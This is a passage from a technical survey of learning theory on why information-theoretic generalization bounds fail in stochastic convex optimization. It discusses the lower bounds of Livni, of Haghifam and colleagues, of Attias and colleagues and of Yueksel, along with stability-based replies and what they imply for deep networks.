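The limits are more serious in stochastic convex optimization, a simplified model of training in which the loss on every example is a convex function of the weights. The weights must stay within distance R of the origin, and the loss has Lipschitz constant L. A learner is ε-accurate if its population loss is at most ε above the lowest possible value. The best algorithms need about (LR/ε)² examples to be ε-accurate, regardless of the number of weights d. But unless the number of examples n grows with d, other weights can fit the training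 data equally well and still generalize badly. Generalization therefore depends on the algorithm, as it does in deep learning.

Precision is not the obstacle here. Since the loss is Lipschitz, a learner can round its weights to a fine grid and lose very little accuracy. Livni nevertheless proved that for every ε-accurate learner with ε below 1/54, some data distribution forces

I(S;W) ≥ Σᵢ I(W;Zᵢ) ≥ constant · d/(ε⁵n⁶)

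apart from logarithmic factors. For a fixed number of examples, the information grows in proportion to the number of weights.

The proof uses the loss ‖w − z‖², where each example z has d coordinates equal to 1/√d or −1/√d. The excess loss is then the squared distance between w and the true mean of z, so an accurate learner must estimate most coordinates of that mean. The fingerprinting lemma, a result from privacy research, implies that any estimate better than a blind guess must correlate with the random deviations of the examples from the mean. Livni shows that a correlation of β between two suitably scaled variables requires at least β⁴/8 nats of information between them, and these amounts add up across the coordinates.

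The constant in the theorem is about 3 × 10⁻²⁹. For n = 50,000 and ε = 1/√n, the theorem alone would not force 2 nats per example until the learner had about 10⁵⁰ weights. A direct calculation for one natural learner gives a more realistic figure. If the true mean is zero, the average of the training examples has a gap of 2/n, or 0.00004, for any d. It contains 6.1 nats per weight, so 16,000 weights are enough to reach 2 nats per example. Adding Gaussian noise that raises the loss by ε leaves about

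(d/2) ln(1 + 1/(nε)) nats

With ε = 1/√n, this reaches 2 nats per example at about 45 million weights. More noise would erase more information, but the learner would no longer be accurate.

The same trade-off explains why the bounds for SGLD seem to be independent of the number of weights, d. They contain the noise level instead, but Livni argues that the noise must grow with d to keep the information small, and that this makes the training loss large.

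For the loss in Livni's example, a bound based on Rademacher complexity limits the generalization gap to order 1/√n, whatever the algorithm and the number of weights. The information bound is therefore worse in this example than the classical kind of bound it was meant to replace.

### Gradient descent

*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) constructs a problem in which the losses reveal the training set. Each example z is a vector of d = 2n² entries, all zero except for a 1 at a random position. The loss is −w·z, and R = 1. Gradient descent runs for n² steps with learning rate n^(−3/2) and usually ends with a weight of 1/√n at every position where a training example has its 1.

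The loss is then −1/√n on a training example and usually 0 on an unused one. For n = 50,000, the gap is 0.0045. But an observer who sees both losses for a pair can almost always tell which example the algorithm used, so each pair contributes nearly the full 0.69 nats. The corresponding bound is about 2.4 for any large n.

Haghifam and colleagues proved that the same failure occurs with CMI, its versions for single pairs, and the information in losses. It also occurs with looser quantities, including the information in predictions and the conditional information that is bounded using gradient incoherence. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues had already obtained a useful bound from stability. For T steps with learning rate η, the gap is at most 4L²η√T + 4L²ηT/n, which is 0.036 here.

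Virtual noise does not solve the problem in general. In a second construction, each example consists of d random bits, and d is so large that thousands of positions are 0 in every training example. Gradient descent moves the weights at those positions by a small but recognizable amount, which identifies the training set. Hiding this movement requires noise with a variance of at least about 1/d in every weight. Across all d weights, that much noise changes the loss by a constant amount. So no noise level makes the bound small, even if it is chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution. The same construction also defeats two PAC-Bayesian bounds with constant probability.

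This second construction needs d = 1.5n²·2ⁿ, which is about 4 × 10¹⁸ for n = 50. It also uses equal noise in all directions and a loss with sharp corners. Haghifam and colleagues think their result casts doubt on such noise as a tool for studying deep learning, but they leave open whether the result extends to smooth losses.

### Every accurate learner reveals its examples

Livni's theorem left open whether a learner needs information about many examples or a lot of information about one, since a single example with d coordinates can contain about d bits. A lower bound on CMI can settle this, because each pair contributes at most 0.69 nats, so a large CMI must come from many pairs. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that for every ε-accurate learner there is a data distribution for which the CMI is at least of order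 1/ε². If the loss is strongly convex (its curvature is at least some positive constant), this lower bound is of order 1/ε.

In both cases, the number of examples needed is also of this order. A learner that uses no more examples than it needs must therefore reveal a constant fraction of the coins, so the CMI bound stays constant as ε goes to zero.

Extra data tightens the bound only slowly. A learner can train on a random subset of about 1/ε² examples and ignore the rest, which keeps the CMI at that level. Leaving out constants, the bound is then 1/(ε√n), which falls to ε only when n reaches 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.01, learning takes about 10,000 examples, but the bound doesn't fall to 0.01 until there are about 100 million.

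Attias and colleagues also showed that the information is concentrated enough for an attacker to use. Their attack takes the trained weights, the data distribution and one example at a time, and tests whether that example was in the training data. It identifies a constant fraction of the training examples, while keeping the probability of wrongly flagging any of n fresh examples below a chosen limit. Therefore, no efficient learner for their problem can base its result on only a small subset of the training data, as a support vector machine often does.

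The theorems require the dimension d to be at least of order n² ln n, which is about 27 billion for n = 50,000, ignoring constant factors. *On Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) extends the study of such attacks to other geometries. According to Yueksel, one of its theorems needs a dimension that grows only in proportion to n.

### The information in tiny loss differences

Loss differences contain at most as much information as the weights, so these lower bounds do not automatically apply to loss differences. Yueksel proved that accurate learning can force the information in loss differences to be large too. The simplest case uses ridge regularization, a penalty of ½‖w‖² on the weights w. Each example z consists of d random signs divided by √d, and the loss is ½‖w‖² − w·z. The average training example minimizes this loss on the training set.

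Suppose that the true mean is zero and the model is the average of n training examples in d dimensions. A training example's inner product with the average is about 1/n larger than an unused example's, because the training example is part of the average. Its loss is therefore lower by about 1/n, which is 0.00002 for n = 50,000. Chance similarities with the other examples add noise to this gap with a standard deviation of √(2/(nd)). The ratio of signal to noise is √(d/(2n)), which does not shrink as n grows if d grows at least in proportion to n.

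| Weights | Coins an observer guesses correctly | Information per pair | Bound scaled by the range of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 53% | 0.0025 nats | 0.14 |
| 50,000 | 76% | 0.20 nats | 1.3 |
| 3,200,000 | nearly 100% | 0.69 nats | 2.4 |

Yueksel's theorem covers linear predictors with weights in the unit ball. The conditions are:

- The loss is a smooth convex function of w·z with a nonzero slope at zero, plus an optional regularizer whose curvature and growth follow the same power r ≥ 2.
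- The examples consist of independent random signs, and d is at least a constant times n.
- The learner is ε-accurate for every distribution of this kind, and n is of the smallest sufficient order, ε^(−2+2/r) with a regularizer.

For at least one of these distributions, the loss differences then contain a constant fraction of a bit per pair. The result cannot hold for each distribution separately, because a learner might always return the same weights, and those could be optimal for one of them. The slope condition is also necessary, because without it weights of zero are optimal for every distribution, and a learner that always returns them stores no information about the training data.

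If an observer sees each loss difference with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ, the total information in the worst case is of order

n/(1 + (τ/ε)²)

The loss differences reveal the coins only if they are measured very precisely. Noise as large as ε leaves a constant fraction of a bit per pair, but the information disappears quickly as the noise grows beyond ε. In the ridge example with many weights, noise of 0.001 leaves only 0.0002 nats per pair.

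The information in the weights does not determine how much survives this noise. Yueksel compares the average z̄ with the rescaled vector z̄/‖z̄‖^(2/3). Each is the output of an optimal learner for its own loss, and each can be computed from the other, so they contain the same information about the data. But when n = 50,000 and the noise is n^(−2/3), or about 0.0007, the first learner's loss differences contain at most about 110 bits in total, while for one distribution the second learner's loss differences contain at least 6,250 bits.

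Scaling the information term by the second moment of each loss difference Xᵢ, instead of by the range of the loss, gives

gap ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √(2·E[Xᵢ²]·I(Xᵢ;Uᵢ))

In the last row of the table, this bound is about 1.2/n, and the gap is 1/n. The root-mean-square of Xᵢ alone gives 1.02/n, so the information term makes the bound slightly worse. Yueksel measured about 0.9 bits in each pair, with d = 64n and n between 50 and 3,000. For ridge regularization, the range-scaled bounds were at least 128 to 6,290 times the gap, while the root-mean-square was only 12 to 13% above it.

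The lower bounds differ in which learners and which quantities they cover.

| Result | Learners | Quantities that stay large | Weights required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livni | All accurate ones | I(S;W) and its single-example version | Many more than examples |
| Haghifam and colleagues, direct | Gradient descent | CMI, including versions for single pairs, predictions and losses | 2n² |
| Haghifam and colleagues, virtual noise | Gradient descent | I(S;W), CMI and two PAC-Bayesian bounds | Exponential in n |
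| Attias and colleagues | All accurate ones | CMI; its single-pair version if the weights stay in the allowed region | About n² ln n |
| Yueksel | Accurate linear predictors | CMI of loss differences | About n |

Livni's lower bound on I(S;W) also applies to any quantity that is provably larger, including sums of squared gradient norms, divergences from a reference distribution and code lengths.

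### Replies that use stability

Bounds that contain more than an information term can avoid these limits. The random projections of Sefidgaran and colleagues give a bound of order 1/√n for the linear loss that Attias and colleagues used. Wang and Mao combined CMI with stability, the amount by which replacing one training example can change the loss. Peng and colleagues report that this combination handles the gradient descent counterexample and all other convex problems with a Lipschitz loss and bounded weights.

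In the problem with a single 1 per example, replacing a training example changes the loss by at most about 1/√n. If the bound uses this number in place of the range of the loss, it stays small even when the information reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats per pair. But a stability proof could use the same number without using information at all. Peng and colleagues add that the combined bound contains many complicated CMI terms, so it is hard to tell how it relates to the trade-off between accuracy and information.

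Their own reply uses the omniscient trajectory, which shifts the weights in the proof after seeing the whole run. For each example i, they shift W to its average over all possible values of that example, with the other n − 1 fixed. The shifted weights contain no further information about example i once the others are known, so the information term is zero. What remains is

gap ≤ (2L/n) Σᵢ E‖W − E[W | all examples except i]‖

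For gradient descent with suitable settings, this is of order 1/√n. In the problem with a single 1 per example, each distance is about 1/√n, so the bound is 0.009 for a gap of 0.0045.

Peng and colleagues conclude that accurate learners can memorize a lot and still lie close to learners that memorize little. However, the proof uses a different shifted learner for each example, and each of these learners may still store everything about the other n − 1 examples. They are also not practical algorithms, since computing the average requires the data distribution. The bound recovers the known stability result up to a constant, though Peng and colleagues acknowledge that most of its information-theoretic components vanish. They also propose a new information measure for other accurate learners, but they describe that result as preliminary, and it requires the training loss to approach its minimum.

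### How much this says about deep networks

The convex results rule out a general theorem that good generalization requires little information in the weights. They use very simple losses and ordinary gradient descent, so the problem arises even without the non-convexity of deep networks. A theory that explains deep learning through I(S;W) would need to use some property of real data or networks that these examples lack.

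One such property may be similarity between examples. In most of the constructions, two examples are nearly perpendicular, so each one changes the weights in its own way. Real images of the same class share many features, and a network can fit many of them with the same change in its weights. This would be consistent with the CIFAR-10 measurements of Harutyunyan and colleagues, in which the predictions for a pair contained far less information about the coin than in the convex examples.

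The type of loss also matters, because Yueksel's effect depends on loss differences that are tiny but reliable. The 0-1 loss has no tiny differences, since an answer is either right or wrong. With zero training error, a gap of 0.00002 means that a pair's loss difference contains only 0.000014 nats on average. For error rates, the convex results are therefore an argument against measuring information in the weights, but not against measuring it in the losses. Haghifam and colleagues note that CMI bounds already achieve the best possible rates for some binary classification problems.

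The number of weights that Yueksel's theorem requires is a weaker objection to applying it to neural networks, because many networks have more weights than training examples. But the theorem concerns linear predictors, where every weight has its own input feature. The last layer of a ResNet-18 receives only 512 features, far fewer than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The theorem would apply more naturally to a very wide network that behaves like a linear function of all its weights, although its features are not independent random signs.

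Memorization can also be necessary for reasons other than convexity. Yueksel cites a proof by Brown and colleagues (2021) that accurate learners for some natural prediction problems must encode much of their training data. All these lower bounds describe the worst distribution in a family, but an engineer has data from only one distribution. Yueksel writes that it remains open how much information a learner must reveal under a single distribution if it is accurate on the whole family.
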